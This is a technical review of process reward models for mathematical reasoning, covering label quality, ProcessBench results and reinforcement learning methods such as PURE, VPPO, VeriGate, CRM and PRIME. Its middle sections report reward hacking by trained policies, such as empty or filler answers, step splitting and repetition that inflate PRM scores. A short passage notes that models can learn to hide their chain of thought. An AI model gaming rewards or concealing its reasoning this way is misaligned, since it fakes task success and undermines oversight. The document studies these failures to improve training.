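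The ProcessBench gap depends heavily on difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels did better than the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM scored 19.4 against 50.7, even though the human labels, from PRM800K, covered only MATH problems. It also flagged errors in more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. We would expect this if the completer often failed to finish hard problems even from correct steps.

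### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. Such answers are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5 per cent of those for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH.

A solution to the fraction problem could contain a second slip that cancels the one in line 4 and gives the right answer, 14. A PRM that detects the slips will rank this solution low and may choose a tidier one with a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses them is at no disadvantage in selecting the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8 per cent of the errors on average, and the one trained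 on PRM800K located 38.2 per cent.

Some PRMs also behave much like ORMs. A solution's total score depends mostly on its lowest step score. For four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including one from Math-Shepherd, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions.

Rollout labels encourage this because nothing is left to complete after the last step, so every rollout ends with the same answer and the label only checks that answer. The earlier labels estimate the chance of passing that check, so multiplying them is a mistake. If a correct attempt at the fraction problem had the values 6/8, 7/8, 7/8, 1 and 1, the product would be only 0.57, even though the last value is 1 and already takes account of every earlier step. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels did better when they used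 only the last score, while products and minimums worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements. Their main comparison used products, so it probably understates how well rollout labels work for choosing answers.

ProcessBench also favours human labels in one respect, because its experts judged correctness, as the PRM800K annotators did. A PRM that scores poorly is bad at locating errors but may still be good at estimating the chance of success.

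### The label depends on the completer

A soft label estimates how often one particular completer will reach the right answer from a partial solution. If a different completer recovered from line 4 five times in eight, the line's soft label would rise from 0.13 to 0.63, although the algebra would still be wrong. A weak completer can also cause a correct line to be labeled as an error. If it succeeds from the correct line 2 only one time in twelve, all eight rollouts will fail about half the time, and the hard rule will then put the error at line 2.

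In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake by running four completers on ProcessBench solutions. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen completers, labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems the completer usually solved, because it could repair the error. On such problems, late labels were usually off by only a step or two, as in the fraction attempt.

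Using a better completer does not reliably make the labels more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, but their test used grade-school problems, where a small model's failures are probably the main source of error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found that they agreed only 61 to 67 per cent of the time. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63 per cent, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

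PRMs trained on these labels make similar mistakes. In one solution that Xie and colleagues examined, a PRM trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37). The same PRM gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

ProcessBench (Zheng et al.) adds that labels tied this closely to one model cannot be expected to suit steps written by another. The same problem arises when the policy changes during training, unless the developer keeps sampling new rollouts from it.

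### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

Zhang and colleagues improved their data with *consensus filtering*, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40 per cent of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

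The filter would remove the fraction attempt, because the rollouts place its error at line 5 and a competent judge would place it at line 4. Filtering therefore removes many recoverable mistakes from the PRM's training data.

In a larger run, the team started with three million samples and kept half. Trained on the filtered data, their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and their 72-billion-parameter version 78.3. Ding and colleagues object that this kind of method mostly transfers a large model's skill to a smaller one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench. Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so labels they agree on are probably more reliable than labels from either alone.

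The two PRMs also beat majority voting on best-of-8, scoring 67.6 and 69.3 against 66.2. However, a 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9, so the larger PRM was only slightly better than it at choosing answers.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard rules that required more successful rollouts. A stricter rule would catch line 4 of the fraction attempt, but results on the unfiltered data got worse as the required number rose, probably because a stricter rule also rejects correct steps in problems that the completer seldom solves.

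### Correcting labels without a larger judge

SCAN uses the completer's own success rate to correct its labels. Ding and colleagues call this rate *self-confidence* and estimate it from many complete attempts at the problem. They keep problems on which self-confidence is high, accept right-answer solutions to them as fully correct, and spend rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Within two steps of the apparent error, they replace the hard label with

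corrected label = soft label / self-confidence, capped at 1

In the fraction attempt, the apparent error is at line 5 and self-confidence is 6/8. Line 3 gets (7/8)/(6/8), which is capped at 1. The hard rule gave line 4 a label of 1, but the corrected label is (1/8)/(6/8), or about 0.17, which is close to the human label.

A PRM trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the one trained on PRM800K. Adding samples from two other completers raised the score to 59.1. Ding and colleagues report that producing good labels with the small model takes only 6 per cent of the computation used by the ordinary rollout method.

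SCAN's claimed advantage over human labels comes from the easier problems, though. The better SCAN model leads the PRM800K model by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, but trails it by 4.8 on OlympiadBench and is level on Omni-MATH. It also marked only 47.8 per cent of the correct OlympiadBench solutions as correct, against 87.3 per cent for the PRM800K model. Ding and colleagues chose the two-step window after comparing results on the same benchmarks, which may have inflated SCAN's scores a little.

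Xie and colleagues use a 7-billion-parameter judge to check whether each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step being labelled. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The one successful rollout after line 4 of the fraction attempt included the correction that 7/14 is not 2/5, so it would count as a failure, and line 4 would get a hard label of 0. With rollouts from a general 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised agreement with human labels from 61 to 68 per cent.

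This check cannot fix the label of a correct step from which every rollout failed. To deal with those steps, Xie and colleagues train a PRM, have it score the training data, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a set amount. They repeat this three times, allowing a smaller difference each time. The PRM trained on the original labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Checking the rollouts raised this to 44.3, and the repeated relabelling raised it to 57.4.

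Replacing labels with the PRM's own predictions could also make its mistakes permanent. The replacement evidently removed more errors than it added on these benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues did not use the PRM in reinforcement learning, which would reward a policy for finding any mistakes that remained.

### A judge that reasons before its verdict

Most PRMs score a step immediately after reading it. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. Training used GRPO and gave the judge a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched a label computed from 16 rollouts.

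Xiong and colleagues also tried labelling steps by the change in value, because the usual hard rule gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent and one that lowers it from 60 to 55. One of their rules divides the value after a step by the value before it and labels the step good if the ratio exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. In the fraction attempt, line 4 has a ratio of (1/8)/(7/8), or 0.14, so this rule marks the mistake that the hard rule missed.

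With 7-billion-parameter models, an ordinary classifier trained on one such set of labels scored 39.7 on ProcessBench, and the reasoning judge scored 61.9. The judge scored 53.8 with the ordinary hard labels, so changing the labels raised its score by about eight points. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts raised the judge's score further, from 61.9 to 64.1.

Most of the improvement came from the way the judge learned from its labels. With the ratio rule, the judge scored 60.5, but only 47.9 when the written analysis was removed. The score fell by the same amount when Xiong and colleagues stopped balancing good and bad steps in the training data, because the judge then approved steps too readily. A model that can already do some algebra can probably work out that 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong, even when the step's label is unreliable, if it can write out its working.

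The judge still depends on rollouts that take a lot of compute. Xiong and colleagues had trained the policy to write fewer, more complete steps, which reduced the average from 9.9 to 6.8 per solution. Even after that, labelling the data took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

### More recent scores

The Qwen PRMs from early 2025 were still doing well in September 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a new way of training PRMs and compares the resulting PRM with older ones on ProcessBench. The new PRM beat the Qwen PRM by 4.2 per cent on the MATH subset, but the Qwen PRM had the best overall result. A PRM trained on automatically produced labels (pseudo-labels) did very badly.

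General reasoning models find errors better than any of these PRMs. When Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in December 2024, they prompted OpenAI's o1-mini to find the first error, and it scored 87.9. General models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is better read as a minimum for current ones. But a general model has to write out its reasoning for every solution it checks, whereas an ordinary PRM scores all the steps in one pass. A PRM therefore needs much less compute to check the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning produces.

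## Reinforcement learning against a fixed process reward model

Several teams have run reinforcement learning with rewards from a fixed PRM, whose weights stay the same while the policy changes. In many runs, the PRM's scores kept rising after the policy had stopped improving at mathematics, and sometimes while the policy was getting much worse.

### From ranking attempts to rewarding them

In best-of-N selection, a flaw in the PRM matters only if one of the N attempts triggers it. Suppose a PRM gives its top score to an empty remark that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. With N = 8, the remark appears in fewer than one selection in a thousand.

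Suppose the same PRM supplies the reward for GRPO, with 8,000 problems and eight attempts at each. The remark appears about six times in one pass through the problems. If it scores 1.0 and the other seven attempts in its group score 0.2, the group mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.26. Every token of the remark then gets a weight of +2.65, and every token of the other attempts gets −0.38. The remark becomes more probable, so it appears in more groups and receives more reward. This stops only when all eight attempts in a group are the remark, and by then the policy writes nothing else.

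ProcessBench and best-of-N tests can't detect this problem, because they use solutions from models that nobody had trained against the PRM in question.

### Two PRMs and thirty hard problems

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, with GRPO on problems from the 30-problem 2024 AIME. They used PRM scores as the only reward, and tracked answer accuracy without using it in training.

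One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork that estimates the chance of success, so the reward was the PRM's score for the last step. The mean reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent.

The other run used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which is designed to detect the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 rounds of training, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM scored this sentence highly because it contains no error. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and used the same PRM to score the solution alone. The score fell by only 0.07 on average, so it depended little on whether the text answered the question.

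The policy trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The mean reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Training had raised it from 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43 per cent of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The remaining 57 per cent doesn't necessarily reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

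Rephrasing ordinary solutions has much less effect. It lowered the average scores of the Qwen PRM and a larger Skywork PRM by 0.01 to 0.02. The comparison is loose because the Skywork PRMs differ in size, but it suggests that a PRM whose scores barely change when ordinary solutions are rephrased can still reward style once a policy trains against it.

These runs are an extreme case because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so even a perfect PRM would have had few correct solutions to reward. Tiwari and colleagues also report no comparison run with an outcome reward, which would probably have taught the policy very little but would not have rewarded an empty sentence. They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, but two PRMs and one small policy are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The runs do show, however, that ordinary GRPO can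 find a weakness in a PRM without anyone looking for one.

### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained on easier problems and attributed much of the reward hacking to how the optimiser combines step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, sometimes giving less weight to later rewards.

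Suppose a PRM gives the first four lines of the fraction attempt scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 2.8. If the policy adds five filler lines, such as "Let us review what we know", and each scores 0.9, the sum rises to 7.3. The attempt still contains the same mistake, and its lowest score is still 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed PURE, which credits each step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps no credit. To approximate this, PURE multiplies each score *r*ᵢ by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

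weight of step *i* = exp(−*r*ᵢ/T) / sum of exp(−*r*ⱼ/T) over all steps *j*

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the weighted scores in the illustration add up to about 0.10 with or without the filler.

The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at round 25. One solution from training had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of which were wrong. Summing made the planning more probable and the incorrect calculations less probable, so the policy learned to describe a solution without carrying it out. By round 80, one policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent at the start to around 30 per cent.

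Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 rounds. The table compares average scores after training with PURE's PRM rewards, with *verifiable rewards* (outcome rewards from checking the answer), and with both. In the combined runs, only a tenth of the problems had an answer to check.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable rewards only | PRM plus 10% verifiable |
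|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer. Runs with the PRM needed about 30 per cent as many rounds to reach the same accuracy on MATH as runs without it. Combining the PRM with answer checking did best with all three models.

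The largest improvement is with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the combination scores 5.0 points higher than verifiable rewards, but 4.5 of those points come from solving nine more of the 40 competition problems in AMC23. The 3.8-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it comes from four of the five benchmarks. All these scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't reflect any later decline.

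### How PURE failed

When the PRM was the only reward, accuracy on the training problems later dropped sharply, at round 270, while the PRM's reward rose. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores steps from left to right, without access to the steps that follow. "Thank you" is harmless if a solution comes after it, and the PRM has no information about whether one will. They saw hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone and consider it inevitable with this kind of PRM.

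Tiwari and colleagues had also used the minimum step score with the Qwen PRM, and their policy's output became almost equally empty. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so the policy gains nothing from filler, but it also has no reason to attempt the difficult part of a problem, where a low score is most likely.

A different failure came from the baseline that the optimiser subtracts from the rewards. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts once for every step. If that average is 0.1, an attempt with ten steps loses 1.0 and an attempt with one step loses 0.1. Since a blank line marked the end of a step, the policy stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into a single step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

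Adding verifiable rewards did not prevent every collapse. One run doubled the PRM rewards and checked answers on a tenth of the problems. Training went normally until round 361, when the policy began producing long, highly repetitive attempts with right answers. The answer check accepted them, and the PRM did not penalise the repetition, which its training data had not covered. By round 365, after only five policy updates, both rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply. Giving repetitive attempts an outcome reward of zero didn't help much, because the policy switched to repetition in different words, which the researchers' detector missed.

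### DeepSeek's attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work for its team. It says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and that their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. It also says reward hacking is inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward. Retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates training.

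The DeepSeek team still considered PRMs useful for reranking finished answers and for guided search, but found that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. The paper gives no measurements from these attempts, so we cannot tell whether combining the scores differently would have helped. The team also cautions that its failure does not rule out building good reasoning models with PRMs.

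### Using the PRM only to find the first error

More recent methods give the PRM a smaller role. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer check to decide whether an attempt succeeded and the PRM only to locate the first error in failed attempts, which is the task ProcessBench measures. Its method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error, a threshold chosen using ProcessBench and the Qwen PRM.

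Every token in a successful attempt gets a credit of 1. In a failed attempt, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average credit from each token's credit to get its weight. If all eight attempts at the fraction problem fail in line 4, GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Under the simplest version of VPPO, if each attempt has five lines of equal length, the average credit is 0.3, so the three correct lines get a weight of +0.2 and the last two get −0.3.

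If six of the eight attempts succeed, the average credit rises to 0.825. The correct lines in the two failed attempts then get −0.325, while the faulty line and the one after it get −0.825. VPPO still discourages the correct lines in this case, though less strongly. For a model that had already been through instruction training, Liu and colleagues recommend setting negative weights on correct lines to zero.

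The case for rewarding these openings is that failed attempts often start well. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88 per cent contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. The team also tried continuing from such openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. For eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team sampled 32 continuations from every opening, which could mean about a thousand extra tries per problem.

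VPPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from GRPO's 33.7 per cent to 35.4 per cent with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6 to 38.0 with Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9 to 44.8 with the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B. A method that mixed the average PRM score into the outcome reward did worse than GRPO with all three models. A PRM that is accurate enough to locate errors can therefore still harm training when its scores are used directly as rewards.

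VPPO had its own form of reward hacking, in which the policy learned to divide its work into many tiny steps. The policy had to number its steps, and Liu and colleagues at first rewarded everything before the faulty step. Splitting a long step that contains an error moves most of its text into steps that count as correct. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the text before the faulty step, using the length of the question as the cut-off. They acknowledge that this is a practical fix and that the method still depends on where the policy ends its steps.

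### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a PRM only when every attempt fails. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, every attempt failed on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems before training and still failed on 39.9 per cent after one pass through the data.

In these groups, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the PRM scores from that step onwards. It then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. The table compares several rewards for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with scores averaged over six benchmarks. "Gated" means the PRM supplies the reward only when every attempt fails.

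| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a later variant) | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, gated | 26.7 |
| Summed PRM scores | 21.7 |
| Summed PRM scores, gated (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Most of the gain here comes from the gate, which raises the product reward from 10.0 to 26.7. VeriGate's way of combining the scores adds only another 1.1 points. VeriGate beats the best outcome-only method in the table by only 1.2 points.

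Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of about 20 per cent for this policy and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, and the absolute improvements are only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. On AIME, the larger policy's score rose from 6.67 to 10.00, which is one more problem out of 30 but counts as a gain of 50 per cent.

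The larger policy also did not collapse when its only reward was the product of PRM scores. It averaged 40.9, compared with 42.0 for GRPO. Severe reward hacking is therefore not inevitable within a few hundred rounds, at least with a stronger starting model.

The paper proves that VeriGate's weights do not change if a policy raises every step's credit in a group by the same amount, or multiplies all the credits by the same positive factor. But filler changes the credits unevenly. In the earlier illustration, five filler lines raise the first line's credit from 2.8 to 7.3, so that line still gets a higher weight after normalisation if the other attempts stay the same. VeriGate therefore still has the weakness that Cheng and colleagues identified in summed scores, but the gate limits it to problems where every attempt fails.

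Agrawal and colleagues also looked for hacking by scoring solutions with a second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, that wasn't used for the training rewards. A policy trained on the product of the Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 with that PRM but only 0.03 with the second one. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 with the Qwen PRM and 0.14 with the second. A large gap between two PRMs could be a useful warning when there is no answer to check. It doesn't measure accuracy, though, as the two policies were almost equally accurate in this test, at 1.7 and 1.6 per cent.

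### Connecting the step scores to the outcome

VPPO and VeriGate both need problems with known answers. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for a PRM that can safely be the only reward. Its method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates the probability *h*ₜ that step *t* is the first wrong step, given that all earlier steps were right. A step counts as wrong here if the attempt can no longer reach the right answer after it.

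reward for step *t* = log(1 − *h*ₜ)

The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole attempt is right. Suppose the five lines of the fraction attempt have *h* values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.40. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.03, −0.02, −2.30 and −0.51, which add up to −2.87, corresponding to a probability of about 0.06.

Lightman and colleagues used the same kind of product to rank solutions, but they trained their PRM to judge each step separately. CRM trains the product itself to be high for attempts with right answers and low for attempts with wrong ones. It also learns where the first error is in wrong attempts, using Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Since no reward can be greater than zero, adding filler steps cannot raise the total reward.

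The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking any answers. With CRM, the policy averaged 48.5 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2 with PURE and 36.9 with an ordinary PRM. The ordinary PRM's reward rose quickly while the policy wrote longer and more repetitive text and its accuracy fell. This did not happen with CRM. Adding verifiable rewards raised CRM's average only slightly, to 49.7.

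The comparison with the ordinary PRM is the most reliable, because the researchers trained both reward models on the same data. CRM's lead over PURE is less certain. Nearly half of that lead comes from the 2024 AIME, where CRM solved five more problems. Cheng and colleagues also got better results from PURE with the same starting model and no verifiable rewards. Their policy scored 81.8 per cent on MATH-500 and 44.7 on OlympiadBench, while CRM scored 77.8 and 39.3. The two teams used different training problems, so these scores don't settle which method is better.

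CRM could still reward an empty answer. The highest possible total is zero, which an attempt gets if the model assigns no risk of error to any step. Training on outcomes should make the model score an attempt without an answer as a failure, but only if the training data contain such attempts. Zhang and colleagues report no collapse into empty answers, though a longer run or a different policy might produce one.

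All the methods above keep the PRM fixed. Another option is to retrain it as the policy changes, as PRIME does.

### Rewards for private reasoning

Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the solution they show the user. Penalising the content of that chain of thought can teach a model to hide its reasoning instead of changing it. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A developer who follows this practice can still use a PRM on the presented solution, but not on the thousands of tokens before it, where credit assignment is hardest.

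## PRIME: updating the reward model as the policy changes

A PRM learns from attempts that some model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the policy writes steps unlike any in the PRM's training data, and the PRM's scores become less reliable. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) retrains the PRM in every round on the policy's latest attempts. This retraining needs only the outcome of each attempt, which the training run has to check anyway.

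### How a frozen PRM goes out of date

The policy may start testing candidate numerators in the fraction problem instead of writing an equation. It could then make new mistakes, such as finding that 4/10 equals 2/5 and accepting it without checking the condition on the denominator. A PRM trained on the policy's old attempts may have had no examples of these mistakes in its training data.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured PRM accuracy by pairing right and wrong attempts from training and counting how often the PRM scored the right one higher. A frozen PRM started with high accuracy but gradually became less accurate, while PRMs that they kept updating became more accurate.

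Collecting new step labels in every round would take too much computation to be a practical remedy. With ten steps per attempt and eight rollouts per step, each attempt needs 80 continuations. PRIME's rounds have 1,024 attempts, so rollout labels would take about 82,000 continuations per round.

### A step score from outcome labels

PRIME avoids step labels by using a method from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Their reward model is an ordinary language model, π_φ, and they compare it with a frozen *reference model*, π_ref. The score of a whole attempt *y* is

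score(*y*) = β log [π_φ(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

Here π(*y*) is the probability a model assigns to the entire text, and β is a constant, 0.05 in both studies. A positive score means that the reward model assigns the text a higher probability than the reference model does.

PRIME trains the reward model like an ORM. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a predicted chance that the answer is right, and the loss penalises the distance between this prediction and the outcome.

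The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each token therefore has its own share of the score:

reward for token *t* = β log [π_φ(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens)]

Yuan and colleagues call a model used this way an *implicit PRM*, because nobody trained it to score steps. They also show what the sum of these rewards up to some point in an attempt means. Let the reference model finish the attempt from there many times, and average the ratio π_φ(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) over the finished texts. Each ending turns up with the probability that π_ref gives it, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. That leaves the sum of π_φ over all possible endings, which is 1, multiplied by the ratio for the part already written. So

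sum of rewards so far = β log [average of e^(score/β) over the reference model's endings]

The running sum is therefore a kind of average of the final scores of attempts with this opening, and a token's reward is how much it changes that average. The average gives more weight to higher scores. Yuan and colleagues prove that it lies between the ordinary mean, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard label.

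The equation holds for any two language models, even if neither was trained on outcome labels. It therefore guarantees that the token rewards agree with the reward model's own scores for finished attempts, but not that those scores are right. The equation also assumes that the model generates every token. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when an agent's environment responds unpredictably, the equation gains extra terms that do not cancel.

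The training also doesn't identify which token is at fault. For each wrong attempt, the loss pushes down the log probability of every token by the same amount, so "call the numerator x" gets the same push as the faulty line 4. The reward model can score the two lines differently only because right attempts push the harmless line back up. GRPO relies on the same averaging across attempts, but the implicit PRM can then use what it has learned to score individual tokens in new attempts.

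### One round of PRIME

PRIME starts with three copies of one model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the reference. Since the reward model and the reference begin identical, every token reward starts at zero.

In each round, the policy generates four attempts at each of 256 problems. A program checks the answers to maths problems and runs tests on code, where the outcome reward is the share of tests passed. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy, and uses the reward model and the reference model to compute token rewards for the remaining attempts. It updates the reward model on the outcomes, then updates the policy.

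In each round, PRIME calculates the token rewards for the policy update before it updates the reward model. Cui and colleagues also tried recalculating them with the updated reward model. This made the reward model more accurate on the current attempts but hardly changed how well the policy trained.

Each token's weight has two parts. The first is the attempt's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other three attempts. If the faulty fraction attempt is the only failure among four, this part is 0 − 1 = −1 for all its tokens. The second is the sum of the token rewards from that token onwards, after PRIME subtracts a baseline computed from the other attempts.

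Suppose the reward model assigns line 4 a probability a hundred times lower than the reference model does, and the two agree about every other line. Line 4 then has a reward of 0.05 × log(0.01) = −0.23. Each line's weight includes its own reward and the rewards of later lines, so if we ignore the baseline, lines 1 to 4 each get a total weight of −1.23 and line 5 gets −1. Within this one attempt, PRIME therefore penalises the three correct lines as much as the mistake, and penalises only the valid algebra after the mistake less.

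The sum of the token rewards from a given token onwards equals the score of the whole attempt minus the running sum before that token. Cui and colleagues tested two ways of using the implicit PRM with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. In one version they subtracted the running sum from the outcome reward, as a baseline. In the other they added the token rewards from each token onwards to the outcome reward, as PRIME does. Because of the equality above, the weights that the two versions give a token differ only by the reward model's score for the whole attempt, which is the same for every token.

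After 240 rounds, plain REINFORCE averaged 36.0 per cent on seven maths and coding benchmarks, the baseline version 36.6 and the PRIME version 37.8. Adding a score for the whole attempt therefore accounted for more of the improvement than distinguishing between tokens, although differences this small could be noise.

Cui and colleagues also describe the token rewards as a form of *reward shaping*, extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee holds only if the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt at a problem, but in PRIME they add up to the reward model's score, which varies between attempts. A wrong score can therefore still make the policy worse.

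### What updating gains and costs

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that had first learned from worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks after 240 rounds. RLOO, described above, compares each attempt with the average of the others.

| Optimiser | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
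| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |

PRIME improved the average with all four optimisers. The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is much larger because it is the difference between the starting model, which scored 28.8 per cent, and the model after 592 rounds, which scored 43.9. Outcome rewards alone improved the average by 8.1 points after 240 rounds.

These figures compare PRIME with using no PRM. To compare frozen and updated PRMs, Cui and colleagues trained a separate model, EurusPRM, by the implicit method on about 500,000 extra attempts. They then ran PRIME with EurusPRM either frozen or updated in every round. Updating EurusPRM gave higher training rewards and test accuracy, but they report these results as curves, not final scores.

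EurusPRM was trained on attempts by various Llama and Qwen models, so it was a poor match for the policy from the start. Updating the PRM may have helped both by correcting that mismatch and by keeping up with later changes in the policy. Updating a PRM for a hundred rounds and then freezing it would have separated the two effects.

The best run replaced EurusPRM with a reward model that began as a copy of the policy and was then trained only on the policy's own attempts. Cui and colleagues suggest that this largely avoids the mismatch. It also removes the need to train a PRM in advance. Using a larger reward model didn't help. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 on six maths benchmarks when trained with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

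A round of PRIME took 680 seconds, 28 per cent longer than the 531 seconds for a round with outcome rewards alone. Nearly all the extra time went to updating the reward model. But PRIME needed only 40 per cent as many rounds to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the total time.

In a longer test, PRIME was still improving after 800 rounds, whereas several of the runs against fixed PRMs collapsed much earlier. Updating the PRM probably explains part of the difference. However, PRIME also checked the answer to every problem and included the result in every token's weight, so the comparison doesn't show that an updated implicit PRM would be safe as the only reward.

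### Finding errors and helping training

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team tested two published versions of EurusPRM on ProcessBench. They scored 31.2 and 31.3, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Even on grade-school problems, both versions wrongly marked errors in more than half of the correct solutions. When used to choose among eight answers, they averaged 61.6 and 62.0, below the 66.2 for a majority vote.

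The exact ProcessBench scores are uncertain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists 34.5 and 46.6 for the same two models. Testers have to choose a threshold to turn a log ratio into a verdict, and different thresholds could explain part of the gap. But when Fan and colleagues trained their own implicit PRM on 197,000 attempts, it scored only 41.5, so the weakness is not unique to EurusPRM.

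Evidence is mixed on how well implicit PRMs choose among sampled answers. In Yuan and colleagues' best-of-N tests, they did better than a PRM trained on rollout labels, which took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Their implicit PRM averaged 49.6 per cent, against 53.8 for a PRM trained on rollout labels and 50.2 for majority voting. The two teams used different training data and base models.

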